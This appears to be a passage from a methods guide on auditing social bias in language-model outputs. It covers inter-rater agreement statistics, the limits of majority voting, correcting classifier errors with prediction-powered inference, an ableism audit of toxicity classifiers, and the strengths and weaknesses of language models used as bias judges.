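Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with AC1, a statistic that computes chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for their trials. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of bias in economic advice for Indian users, reports an adjusted kappa that depends only on the observed agreement and the number of labels. In the invented example, the adjusted kappa is 0.80 for both models, while AC1 is higher for the second model (0.89) than for the first (0.80).

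These higher numbers can be misleading in a study of bias. Both readers called only two of the second model's texts harmful, out of 12 that at least one of them did. They agree that most of the texts are fine but rarely agree on which ones are harmful, which is what the study is about. The low kappa reflects this disagreement. Publishing the four counts shows both the agreement on harmless texts and the disagreement on harmful ones, and adding texts that are likely to be harmful gives a better test of whether readers can agree on them.

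James recommends weighted kappa for two readers using a five-point scale, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger panels in which not everyone rates every text. In Suvarna and colleagues' data, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. Glenn and colleagues advise against kappa for best-worst scaling. Disagreement about two nearly equal texts is useful there because it gives the texts similar scores, but it lowers kappa.

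Like automatic scores, ratings can be consistent without being valid, for example if the guidelines count only slurs as harmful.

### Error or a different position

Readers may disagree because someone was careless, because the question was unclear or because they hold different views. Showing each reader a few texts twice helps to tell these causes apart. Readers who answer differently the second time are adding noise to the ratings. If a reader gives the same unusual answer both times, they probably mean it, though they may have understood the question differently.

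It is also useful to ask readers to highlight the words behind their judgement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified the label. They disagreed on the label for 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the only disagreement was over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

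Carelessness doesn't seem to have caused those splits, because it should have led workers who chose different labels to highlight different words. Their highlights overlapped about as much as those of workers who chose the same label (0.59 compared with 0.57, where 1 means identical words). Many of them seem to have noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds when labelling it. Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell whether those thresholds reflect culture or personal taste, because the dataset doesn't record who the workers were.

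Readers' identities affect their ratings, but knowing a reader's age or gender helps little in predicting them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. All demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the requests, which ranged from innocent to criminal, so traits could not have explained a large share. Traits may matter more among texts of similar severity.

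In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, using models that allowed for some individuals rating everything more harshly. In two of the datasets, no reader trait had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of one of the two had found such effects. The match between reader and text mattered more. For example, hateful words raised older readers' ratings more than younger readers', and women may have rated comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic.

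Attitudes were sometimes more informative. In a third dataset, ratings depended on how much importance readers attached to protecting vulnerable people. Maurer and colleagues split these readers into two demographically similar halves and found this effect in both, but only about half of all the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the best predictor was whether the reader wanted the comment removed. Asking this is nearly the same as asking for the rating again, so the answer explains little about why people disagree.

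A panel with the right percentage of each group may still be unrepresentative, especially if it includes only two or three members of a small group. Researchers can recruit more readers from the groups the texts describe and ask all readers about relevant experiences and beliefs. Maurer and colleagues suggest concentrating the extra ratings on texts where readers are likely to differ, which also makes a varied panel more affordable.

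### What a majority vote hides

Researchers commonly reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. Suppose one in ten readers belongs to a group, and every member finds a certain text demeaning while nobody else does. A panel of three random readers would label the text harmless 97% of the time. Adding more readers from the same pool makes that result more likely.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority votes typically favour a Western, White, male perspective. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, however, a majority vote by a panel made up mostly of people outside a group would have labelled some posts toxic that members of the group found harmless. A filter based on those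 labels could remove what members write about themselves.

A majority vote can hide objections even within the group a sentence describes. A third of the disabled readers in Smith and colleagues' study found the sentence about the coffee ableist, so a vote among disabled readers alone would still have cleared it. Le Jeune and colleagues took the median of about eight ratings for each pair of traits and, to avoid overclaiming, counted a pair as harmful only if the median was at least 4 out of 5. Under this rule, 15% of the pairs counted as harmful, and any pair that only three of eight readers strongly objected to was left out.

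The simplest remedy is to publish every rating, with as much information about the reader as privacy allows. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists many datasets that record readers' backgrounds and sometimes their attitudes. With this information, a study can report that six of ten members of a group and one of ten outsiders found a text demeaning, which is more useful than the label "harmless". If a decision requires a single label, the researcher should say whose judgement the label follows and why.

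### An early study of ChatGPT and nationality

Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, combined automatic scores, best-worst scaling and a model judge. In May 2023, they asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, about the people of 195 countries. They used three prompts in Chinese and English at four temperatures, which produced 195 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 4,680 texts after they merged repeated answers. They then removed the names of the nationalities from the texts.

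The automatic scores were mostly positive. Almost no text counted as hate speech, and average sentiment was higher than in older texts by GPT-2, though those came from a different prompt. Regard depended heavily on the question. These are the results for the English texts, with ranges across the four temperatures:

| Prompt asked for | Mean sentiment (0 to 1) | Texts with negative regard |
|---|---|---|
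| Stereotypes about the people | 0.82 to 0.87 | 76% to 78% |
| What we know about them | 0.996 | 1% to 5% |
| Their strengths and weaknesses | 0.96 to 1.00 | 13% to 38% |

With the first prompt, the same texts had positive sentiment on average and mostly negative regard. This fits the earlier finding that sentiment and regard measure different things, but the classifiers were designed for sentences, and the English texts averaged 129 words. An accurate answer to a question about stereotypes will also contain unflattering claims, whether or not the answer presents them as true.

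For the human ratings, Zhu and colleagues arranged the 780 Chinese texts from the stereotype prompt in 2,340 sets of four, so that each text appeared 12 times. Of three annotators with master's degrees in linguistics, two marked the friendliest and most offensive text in each set. They discussed and corrected conflicting answers in the first seven rounds, and the third annotator decided in the other nine. The final kappa was 0.729, but Zhu and colleagues don't state whether they computed it before or after the corrections. *RupeeBias* compares its validators' first independent ratings, which is safer because discussion raises agreement.

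The sets yielded 11,700 comparisons between pairs, which a statistical model used to estimate a score for each text. Texts about African countries tended to rank as more offensive. Texts about countries with higher income per person, human development and happiness ranked as friendlier. Rich countries tend to do well on all three measures, so these aren't three separate findings.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's texts seem positive but contain subtle bias. The ranking supports a difference between countries, but readers saw only answers to the question about stereotypes, so its contrast with the positive scores is partly due to the different prompts. Best-worst scaling would also have produced a "most offensive" end of the ranking even if all the texts were mild. With only three readers, nearly all of the 195 nationalities had no reader of their own to judge how they were described.

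### ChatGPT as a judge of its own texts

Zhu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate the texts from the stereotype prompt. On a scale from 1 (friendliest) to 5 (most offensive), it gave most of them a neutral 3. After they added two example ratings to the instructions, it gave a 4 or 5 to texts about 20 to 28 countries, depending on the temperature. Most of these countries were in Africa. The example rated 5 described a poor, war-torn Muslim country, so the high ratings may partly reflect similarity to that example.

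The judge did better when choosing the friendlier of two texts, with an F1 score of 0.746 measured against the readers' choices. F1 combines the share of the judge's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and guessing between two options gives about 0.5. Four smaller models trained on the readers' choices scored between 0.485 and 0.520.

The order of the texts affected ChatGPT's answers, however. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the Chinese comparisons in the same order, the kappa between the two rounds was 0.850. When they reversed the order, it fell to 0.609, and for English texts it fell from 0.748 to 0.549. They used whichever answer ChatGPT gave in at least two of three rounds, but two of those rounds had the same order. If ChatGPT always chose the first text, the text shown first in those two rounds would win. Using each order equally often and treating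 contradictory answers as ties would have been safer.

### Pay and the effect on readers

The linguists earned 0.75 RMB per set. A Chinese text averaged 244 characters, so a set was nearly 1,000 characters long. A linguist who spent two minutes on each set would earn 22.50 RMB an hour, while one who spent four minutes because the comparisons were difficult would earn 11.25 RMB.

Paying per item encourages readers to rush, which affects the data. According to James, time pressure makes judgements superficial and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, while long sessions without breaks make ratings more erratic. James recommends timing the work in advance, paying a fair hourly rate based on those times and paying more for difficult items. A pilot with a few readers is enough to set the rate.

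Reading demeaning texts can also be distressing, especially for members of the group described. Zhu and colleagues monitored their readers' state of mind and considered the risk low because ChatGPT rarely wrote anything openly offensive. But the texts they gave readers came from the prompt most likely to produce offensive ones. Muhumuza and colleagues ask for clear content warnings, voluntary participation, appropriate pay and mental-health support. They also warn against treating a few recruits as spokespeople for a whole community. Researchers can further reduce distress by giving each person fewer texts, mixing in harmless ones and letting people skip a text or stop without losing pay.

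## Testing scores against readers and correcting the bias estimate

Researchers can check automatic scores against readers' ratings of some of the same texts. They often summarize the match in one number. Sheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, for example, found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between sentiment programs' scores and human ratings of sentiment. A high correlation isn't enough, however, because an estimate of bias compares two groups and can be wrong if the program makes different mistakes about each.

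### An accurate classifier that hides a gap

In an invented study, a classifier scores 1,000 texts about each of two groups. It flags 20% of the texts about group A and 22% of the texts about group B as negative, a gap of 2 percentage points. Readers then judge a further 100 randomly chosen texts per group, which the classifier also scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged texts | 20 | 22 |
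| Flagged texts that readers find negative | 18 | 20 |
| Unflagged texts | 80 | 78 |
| Unflagged texts that readers find negative | 4 | 15 |
| **Share that readers find negative** | **22%** | **35%** |

The classifier finds a gap of 2 points, while the readers find a gap of 13. It still agrees with the readers on 177 of the 200 texts, or 88.5%, and its labels have a correlation of 0.71 with theirs. Many researchers would accept the classifier on the basis of those two figures.

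To see why, researchers have to compute the errors for each group separately. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, list several measures for this, including the following:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (texts on which classifier and readers agree) | 94% | 83% |
| True positive rate (negative texts that the classifier flags) | 82% | 57% |
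| False positive rate (other texts that it flags) | 3% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value (flagged texts that are negative) | 90% | 91% |
| Negative predictive value (unflagged texts that are not negative) | 95% | 81% |

The classifier misses 4 of the 22 negative texts about group A but 15 of the 35 about group B, perhaps because the texts about B are more often condescending than openly hostile. A text it flags is equally likely to be negative whichever group it is about, so a researcher who checked only the flagged texts would not notice this difference. Nor would a researcher who calculated a single kappa for all 200 texts.

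These rates are uncertain because there are so few negative texts. The 25-point difference between the true positive rates has a 95% interval from about 2 to 48 points. Gao and Gronsbell narrow such intervals by also using unlabelled cases. For each group, they fit a model that predicts the human label from the classifier's score and other known facts, then average its predictions over those cases. In two medical audits, this roughly halved the variance.

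Errors can distort a gap even when they are equally common in both groups. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use a standard equation that, in the terms of the table, reads

share flagged = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × share negative

If both error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the expression in brackets. With group A's rates for both groups, the measured gap would have been 0.79 × 13, or about 10 points. Equal error rates therefore make a gap look smaller, but they can't create one, and they can't reverse it unless the classifier is worse than guessing. Unequal error rates can make a gap look smaller, create one where none exists, or reverse it.

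In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, a 2023 study, the association between being a refugee and having low educational ambitions changed direction depending on whether experts or ChatGPT labelled the data. It was positive and significant with the experts' labels, but negative and not significant with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since, but any labeller whose errors depend on the group can cause the same problem.

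Highly accurate automatic labels can still distort an estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study whose automatic labels were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals computed from those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained text classifiers and found only one that reported correcting for classification errors.

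### Correcting the gap

The ratings can be used to correct the classifier's result. For each group, with 1 for a negative text and 0 for any other,

corrected rate = classifier's rate in the scored texts + mean of (human label − classifier label) in the texts read

In group A, the readers add four negative texts that the classifier missed and remove two that it flagged wrongly, which raises the rate from 20% to 22%. In group B, they add 15 and remove two, which raises the rate from 22% to 35%. The corrected gap between the groups is 13 points.

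The ratings alone give the same gap here, because the classifier happened to flag the same share of texts in both samples. The advantage of including the classifier is a more precise estimate. With *N* scored texts and *n* texts read,

variance of the corrected rate = variance of classifier labels / *N* + variance of (human label − classifier label) / *n*

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of classifier labels | 0.160 | 0.172 |
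| Variance of human labels | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Variance of (human label − classifier label) | 0.060 | 0.153 |
| Variance of the corrected rate | 0.00076 | 0.00170 |

The variance of the gap is the sum of the two corrected variances, 0.00246. Its square root gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 23 points. The estimate from the ratings alone has a standard error of 6.3 points and an interval from about 1 to 25. Without the classifier, readers would have to judge about 162 texts per group instead of 100 for the same precision.

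The formulas come from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who gave the method its name. They point out that survey statisticians already used this estimate of an average, under the name "difference estimator". Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, which corrects the label of each text:

corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of being read

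The last term applies only to texts that readers have judged. If readers judge one text in ten, a negative text that the classifier missed gets a corrected label of 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, because it stands in for similar texts that nobody judged. Researchers can use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to estimate the gap while allowing for differences between prompts.

Scoring more texts helps only up to a point. With a million scored texts per group, the interval in the example would still run from about 4 to 22 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 texts that readers judged. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, readers would have to judge about 670 texts per group if the classifier scored 1,000, or about 340 if it scored 10,000. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for planning such studies.

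### Weighting the classifier

A poor classifier can make the corrected estimate less precise than the ratings alone. If a classifier flagged texts by tossing a coin, the corrected rate for group A would have 2.6 times the variance of the readers' own rate. To avoid this, researchers can multiply the classifier's labels by a weight, λ:

corrected rate = mean human label + λ × (classifier's rate in the scored texts − its rate in the texts read)

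A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, even if the automatic score is biased. The best weight depends on how closely the classifier's labels follow the readers'. In the example, the best weights are about 0.77 for group A and 0.65 for group B, and using them narrows the interval to about 4 to 22 points. The weight also lets researchers combine measures on different scales, such as sentiment scores from −1 to 1 and ratings from 1 to 5.

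Some classifiers give a probability as well as a label. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a language model's probabilities instead of only its top label can affect how precise the corrected result is. This makes sense because the classifier would flag neither a text with a 49% probability of being negative nor one with a 1% probability, but the first is more likely to be a miss.

An older correction, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, works backwards from the error rates:

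share negative = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this older method in large samples. The difference is considerable in the example. For group B, the older method divides by 0.54, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator. Its interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 27 points, wider than the interval from the ratings alone.

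### What the correction assumes

The correction works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided researchers choose the texts for reading at random, or at least with known probabilities. If they pick texts that look interesting, the classifier's average error on those texts may differ from its average error on the rest. Even a random sample can become unrepresentative if readers skip some of the texts. Readers should be allowed to skip upsetting texts, but if most of those are about group B, the remaining texts will make the classifier look better than it is for that group. Researchers can offer skipped texts to other readers and report how many texts nobody wanted to rate.

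The texts that people rate must also come from the same source as the texts that the classifier scores. Human ratings of one model's stories can't safely correct the classifier's scores for stories from the model's next version, because the new stories may contain kinds of insults that the classifier misses more often.

Researchers must correct the classifier using ratings it was not trained on, or its errors will look too small. Egami and colleagues divide the rated texts into parts and use each part to correct a classifier trained on the others.

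The variance formula assumes the texts are independent, so the interval will be too narrow if all 100 texts per group come from five templates. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when readers and the classifier seldom disagree, as in group A, where the correction is based on six disagreements.

Finally, the method assumes the readers' labels are correct. Egami and colleagues warn that errors in those labels carry over into the result. If the readers overlook condescension towards group B, the corrected gap will be too small, no matter how many texts they judge.

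### How well it works on real texts

Egami and colleagues tested their correction on datasets that already had human labels, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. In one test, Google's language model flan-ul2 labelled about 500 texts per dataset, and the researchers used 100 of the human labels to correct its estimates of how common each label was. For misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate and its estimates were off by 9 points on average. For toxicity, it was 56.6% accurate and its estimates were off by about 35 points. The correction removed nearly all of this bias in both datasets. For misinformation, it also reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with the human labels alone to 4.3. For toxicity, where the model's labels were less accurate, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

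In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with less encouraging results. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of which concerned differences between groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. Some tasks had a high risk of wrong conclusions even though the models labelled the texts very accurately, and agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk.

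Replacing some of the models' labels with human ones left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. A correction that used 100 human labels could reduce this to the intended 5%, but corrections also increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best results on average.

This seems to conflict with the worked example, in which the classifier makes the estimate more precise. One possible reason is that many of the models' labels were too inaccurate to add much. Researchers also have to estimate the weight from the same small sample of ratings, which introduces further error. The number of missed differences is higher partly because the corrected interval accounts for the classifier's errors, while an uncorrected estimate can look conclusive only because it ignores them. It therefore makes sense to report the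 result from the ratings alone beside the corrected one.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes tutorials for two software packages, ppi_py for prediction-powered inference and dsl for design-based supervised learning.

### Choosing the texts to read

The simplest method is to pick the same number of texts at random for each group. This works for any scorer, and the researcher can later reuse the ratings to test a different one. But readers may spend most of their time on harmless texts.

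Alternatively, researchers can divide the texts into bands by score and randomly choose a set number from each band. Suppose they read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged texts per group in the example, and find the same shares of negative texts as before. If they pool the 100 texts, they get about 48% negative for group A and 55% for group B, a gap of about 8 points. Both rates are far too high because half of the texts read were flagged, compared with about a fifth of all texts. To correct this, researchers can weight each text by the number of scored texts it represents. For group B, the 50 flagged texts represent 220 scored texts, so each counts 4.4 times, while the 50 unflagged texts represent 780, so each counts 15.6 times. The weighted rates are again 22% for group A and 35% for group B.

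However, this equal split would make the interval slightly wider than with 100 random texts, from about 2.5 to 23.5 points, because most of the uncertainty is about the many unflagged texts. Reading flagged and unflagged texts in their natural proportions would give about 4 to 22 points. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) shows that choosing the bands and the number of texts per band well can make intervals substantially narrower when the scorer's accuracy varies between bands. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, however, random sampling did about as well as choosing texts on which the model was unsure or likely to be wrong.

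Some researchers have readers judge only the texts with the most extreme scores. This gives striking examples and tests whether the scorer is right when it is most confident, but it can't show what the scorer missed. Sentiment programs rate the GPT-2 sentence about the pimp as neutral, so readers would never see it. If the 15 negative texts about group B that the classifier missed all had neutral scores, readers would see none of them and might report near-perfect agreement with the classifier.

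Reweighting can't correct a sample that includes only texts with extreme scores. Egami and colleagues require every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being read, and texts with middling scores have none. Choosing whole groups by their scores causes a similar problem, as when Venkit and colleagues used VADER to select countries for their study with readers. Researchers who want extreme examples for interviews can add them to a random sample, as long as they exclude those examples from the correction or weight them correctly.

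### Correcting towards different readers

A correction moves the classifier's result towards the judgement of whoever gave the ratings. If groups of readers disagree, there may be no single right answer. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) therefore estimates a separate average for each group. One test used 1,000 existing ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are and divided the readers into three age groups.

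Ratings from GPT-5.2 alone were a poor substitute for readers' ratings. Even with a few example ratings in the prompt, the confidence intervals contained the readers' average 53% of the time, against a target of 90%. Asking the model to answer as a person of a certain background lowered this to 13%. After correction with a sample of human ratings, the intervals contained the readers' average 95% of the time.

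Mehrotra and colleagues also tried to collect ratings more efficiently. Their program starts with a random sample, identifies which readers' ratings the model predicts worst, and requests more ratings from similar readers. For offensiveness, it collected an average of 25.8 ratings from people aged 50 and over, compared with 21.6 under random sampling. The error for this age group fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the average error across all three groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Requesting more ratings from one group may be worthwhile if the study is mainly about that group's view, but it leaves fewer ratings from the other groups.

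### An audit of ableist comments

Phutane and colleagues compared automatic scores with the judgement of disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mostly from social media. Of these, 175 were ableist, and about two thirds of those were implicitly so, for example because they were patronizing. The other 25 either had nothing to do with disability or described personal experiences of it.

In total, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated up to ten comments each, from 1 to 10, for toxicity and ableism. All of them lived in the United States. The researchers also obtained toxicity scores from three commercial classifiers, and asked four language models to rate both qualities and explain their ableism ratings. These are the average toxicity ratings:

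| | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 4.52 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 3.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 3.31 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 3.40 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | 1.82 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | 2.05 |
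| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | 1.44 |

The classifiers' averages for ableist comments are 3 to 4 points below those of disabled people. (The text of the article gives their overall average as 2.46, which doesn't match its table.) Adding a constant to every score wouldn't fix this, because the classifiers are much closer to disabled people on the other comments. The article states that all three classifiers also underrated those comments, but its detailed results show a significant difference only for Azure.

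A classifier's score may express how likely a comment is to be toxic, while the readers rated how toxic it is, so the difference in averages is hard to interpret. Correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the comments. The correlation with disabled people's ratings was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI's classifier. For the language models, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on the ableist comments. The language models came closer to the readers' average ratings, but there is no clear sign that they ranked the comments better than the classifiers did.

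The largest disagreements were often about flattering remarks. Disabled readers gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Models also rated some comments too high. One comment objected to a slur against people with dwarfism. Claude rated its ableism at 6.6 and Llama at 6.0, but disabled readers gave it 1.33. A moderation system based on such ratings could remove posts in which disabled people object to insults.

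Non-disabled people rated the toxicity of ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did. If researchers had used only non-disabled readers to correct the classifiers, they would have removed only part of the error.

The audit is good evidence that the classifiers miss much of what disabled people find harmful, but it can't be used to correct the bias estimate in a study of generated stories. Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, so the sample doesn't show how often the classifiers would err on ordinary text. The audit also has no ratings of comments about another group, so it can't show whether the error is larger for disability. The comparison between human raters and language models is weaker still because only the humans received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

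Another 40 disabled people assessed the language models' explanations for 25 of the comments. They appreciated that the models recognized common forms of ableism, but found many explanations vague. For example, one comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that the comment wrongly treated disabilities as mutually exclusive, while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight. Participants also objected to explanations that invented context. One comment asked whether someone's reproductive system worked, and Gemini's explanation was that the question implied disabled people can't have sex. Several participants thought this read too much into the comment.

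Many participants found the models' tone clinical or judgemental, and wanted explanations that would teach the person who had made the remark. The tone may be partly due to the prompt, which allowed the models to be as "candid, blunt, and elaborate" as they liked. Participants also knew that an AI had written the explanations, which may have made the tone seem colder.

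## Using language models as judges in place of readers

A study may generate a hundred thousand texts, far more than the few hundred that readers can judge, so some researchers use a language model as a judge. It costs less than a panel of readers and, unlike a sentiment program, can apply a written definition of harm. Researchers still have to find out where its ratings differ from people's.

### Setting up a judge

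Writing the prompt takes most of the effort. The prompt contains a definition of bias, the text to be judged, and the answer format, such as yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a choice between two texts. It can also include examples that people have already rated. For the story assistant that seems to make older characters helpless, an evaluator might define the harm as presenting incompetence as part of age, then ask the model to rate how strongly a story does this, from 1 to 5, and to identify the sentence that decided the rating.

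The wording of a judge's prompt affects its verdicts. *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a judge with two prompts. With the "bias" prompt, the judge decided whether a model's answer agreed with a biased opinion, under the instruction that factual statements without unfair implications don't count. With the "logic" prompt, it decided whether the answer enforced, agreed with, was neutral towards or negated the opinion. The two prompts produced the same verdict for 79% of answers, with a kappa of only 0.53.

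Including definitions and examples in the prompt can help a model judge texts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small Llama model label reports of antisemitic incidents. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, and examples helped most with actions, such as assaults. But Liu and Chu (2025) found in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* that adding examples did not bring models' judgements of biased scenarios closer to people's. Researchers can test a prompt with and without examples on texts that readers have already rated.

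### Context, reasons and shared blind spots

Unlike a sentiment program, a language model used as a judge has learned what people think of pimps, so it can recognize that GPT-2's sentence about the pimp is demeaning and explain why. This may be one reason language models came closer to disabled readers' average ratings than toxicity classifiers did in the audit by Phutane and colleagues.

A judge can also read too much into a text. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people's and language models' labels for anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. In some ambiguous comments, the models inferred a reference to immigrants where an expert found no clear one. Asking a judge for its reasons can expose such mistakes, but someone other than the judge should check those reasons, because Liu and Chu found that models prefer their own explanations.

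A judge may also miss the biases of the model whose texts it rates, since both probably learned from similar writing. If that writing usually portrays poor people as uneducated, the rated model may repeat the pattern in its stories and the judge may not mark it as biased.

### Which stereotypes models underrate

Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 language models in their study the same questions about pairs of traits that they had asked their readers. Each model rated every pair three times. The models' average harm ratings correlated with the readers' at 0.62 (Spearman) and 0.64 (Pearson). Averaging over 23 models smooths out their individual mistakes, so a single model might match readers less closely.

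Models gave lower harm ratings than readers did to pairs involving age, marital status, politics, education, employment, income, religion, immigration status, or living in a city or the countryside. The average difference for each of these attributes was between 0.13 and 0.31 points on the five-point scale. Models rated gender pairs 0.12 points higher than readers did. American, European and Chinese models showed a similar pattern after adjusting for how harsh each model's ratings were overall. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that safety training has concentrated on gender and neglected social class. Their readers were about 90% White and all lived in the UK, so a different panel might differ from the models on other attributes.

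Differences of this size can distort a comparison. Suppose readers give stories about women and stories about poor people the same average harm rating, 3.50. If a judge rates the stories about women 0.12 too high and those about poor people 0.31 too low, its averages are 3.62 and 3.19, and the gap of 0.43 comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Education, employment and income were also among the attributes that produced the most harmful pairs in the stories. A developer who used a model to filter its own stories would therefore miss the most harm where harm is most common. The filter would still catch some of it, because every model rated some of its own pairs as harmful. However, the models and readers rated short descriptions of statistical patterns, not the stories, so the study can't show whether a model would notice a condescending line in a story.

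### High agreement when one answer is common

When Le Jeune and colleagues reduced the ratings to "harmful" or "harmless", models agreed with readers 77% of the time. But only about 15% of the pairs were harmful by the readers' ratings, so a judge that called every pair harmless would have agreed with readers about 85% of the time.

The same problem affects a study of images. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, had six models create photos, storyboards and comics from ambiguous prompts. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab, and one of them struggles with the app. The researchers labelled each image as biased, counter-biased or neutral, depending on whom it showed struggling, and compared their labels with those of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the results of both studies beside what a fixed answer would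 achieve:

| Material | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement from a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits | 77% | about 85% ("harmless") |
| Images from proprietary models | 69.5% | about 39% ("neutral") |
| Images from open models | 92.7% | 93.6% ("neutral") |

The open models often failed to draw the details in the prompt, so nearly all their images were neutral. The judge's 92.7% accuracy on those images is therefore weaker evidence of skill than its 69.5% on the proprietary models' images. The error rate of about 30% on the proprietary models' images is still high, especially as the researchers had agreed with each other almost perfectly in a pilot (a kappa of 0.98). Park and colleagues kept the manual labels for their main results.

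### Missed bias and false alarms

Liu and Chu measured how often 12 models called biased scenarios unbiased. Averaged over four datasets, the rate ranged from 2.99% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33.04% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 11.57%. Larger models did not always make fewer of these errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 missed 4.24% of the biased scenarios, while the 14-billion-parameter version missed 10.86%.

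However, all the scenarios counted as biased, so a judge that always answered "biased" would have a perfect score of 0%. The small Qwen model may be a good judge or may just answer "biased" too readily, and unbiased texts are needed to tell which. Some of the misses are also debatable, because the scenarios based on BBQ counted picking a person without evidence as bias even if the choice went against the stereotype. Models missed these cases more often.

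Nikeghbal and colleagues compared model judges with human annotators on a set of answers that included unbiased ones. Four annotators labelled 300 answers each, two using the bias prompt and two using the logic prompt. The annotators agreed moderately with each other (kappa of 0.54 for the bias prompt and 0.55 for the logic prompt). Granite Guardian, a model that IBM trained to detect harmful content, had an average kappa of only 0.10 with the annotators.

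Some answers contained offensive language but were not biased against the group in question. The judge with the bias prompt tended to flag them, while the same model with the logic prompt often didn't. When the two prompts gave different verdicts on answers from this part of the test, the logic prompt matched the majority of the annotators 83% of the time. That figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't measure the judge's overall accuracy. But it suggests that a judge can flag offensive language as bias, as toxicity classifiers do.

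### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tried using a model for an earlier step, deciding which stereotypes a benchmark should contain. They surveyed 203 Jewish people about antisemitism, and human annotators turned the written answers into short statements of stereotypes. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 do the same for this survey and for the LGBTQ+ survey behind WinoQueer. They made the task easier by having the model produce as many statements per answer as the annotators had found.

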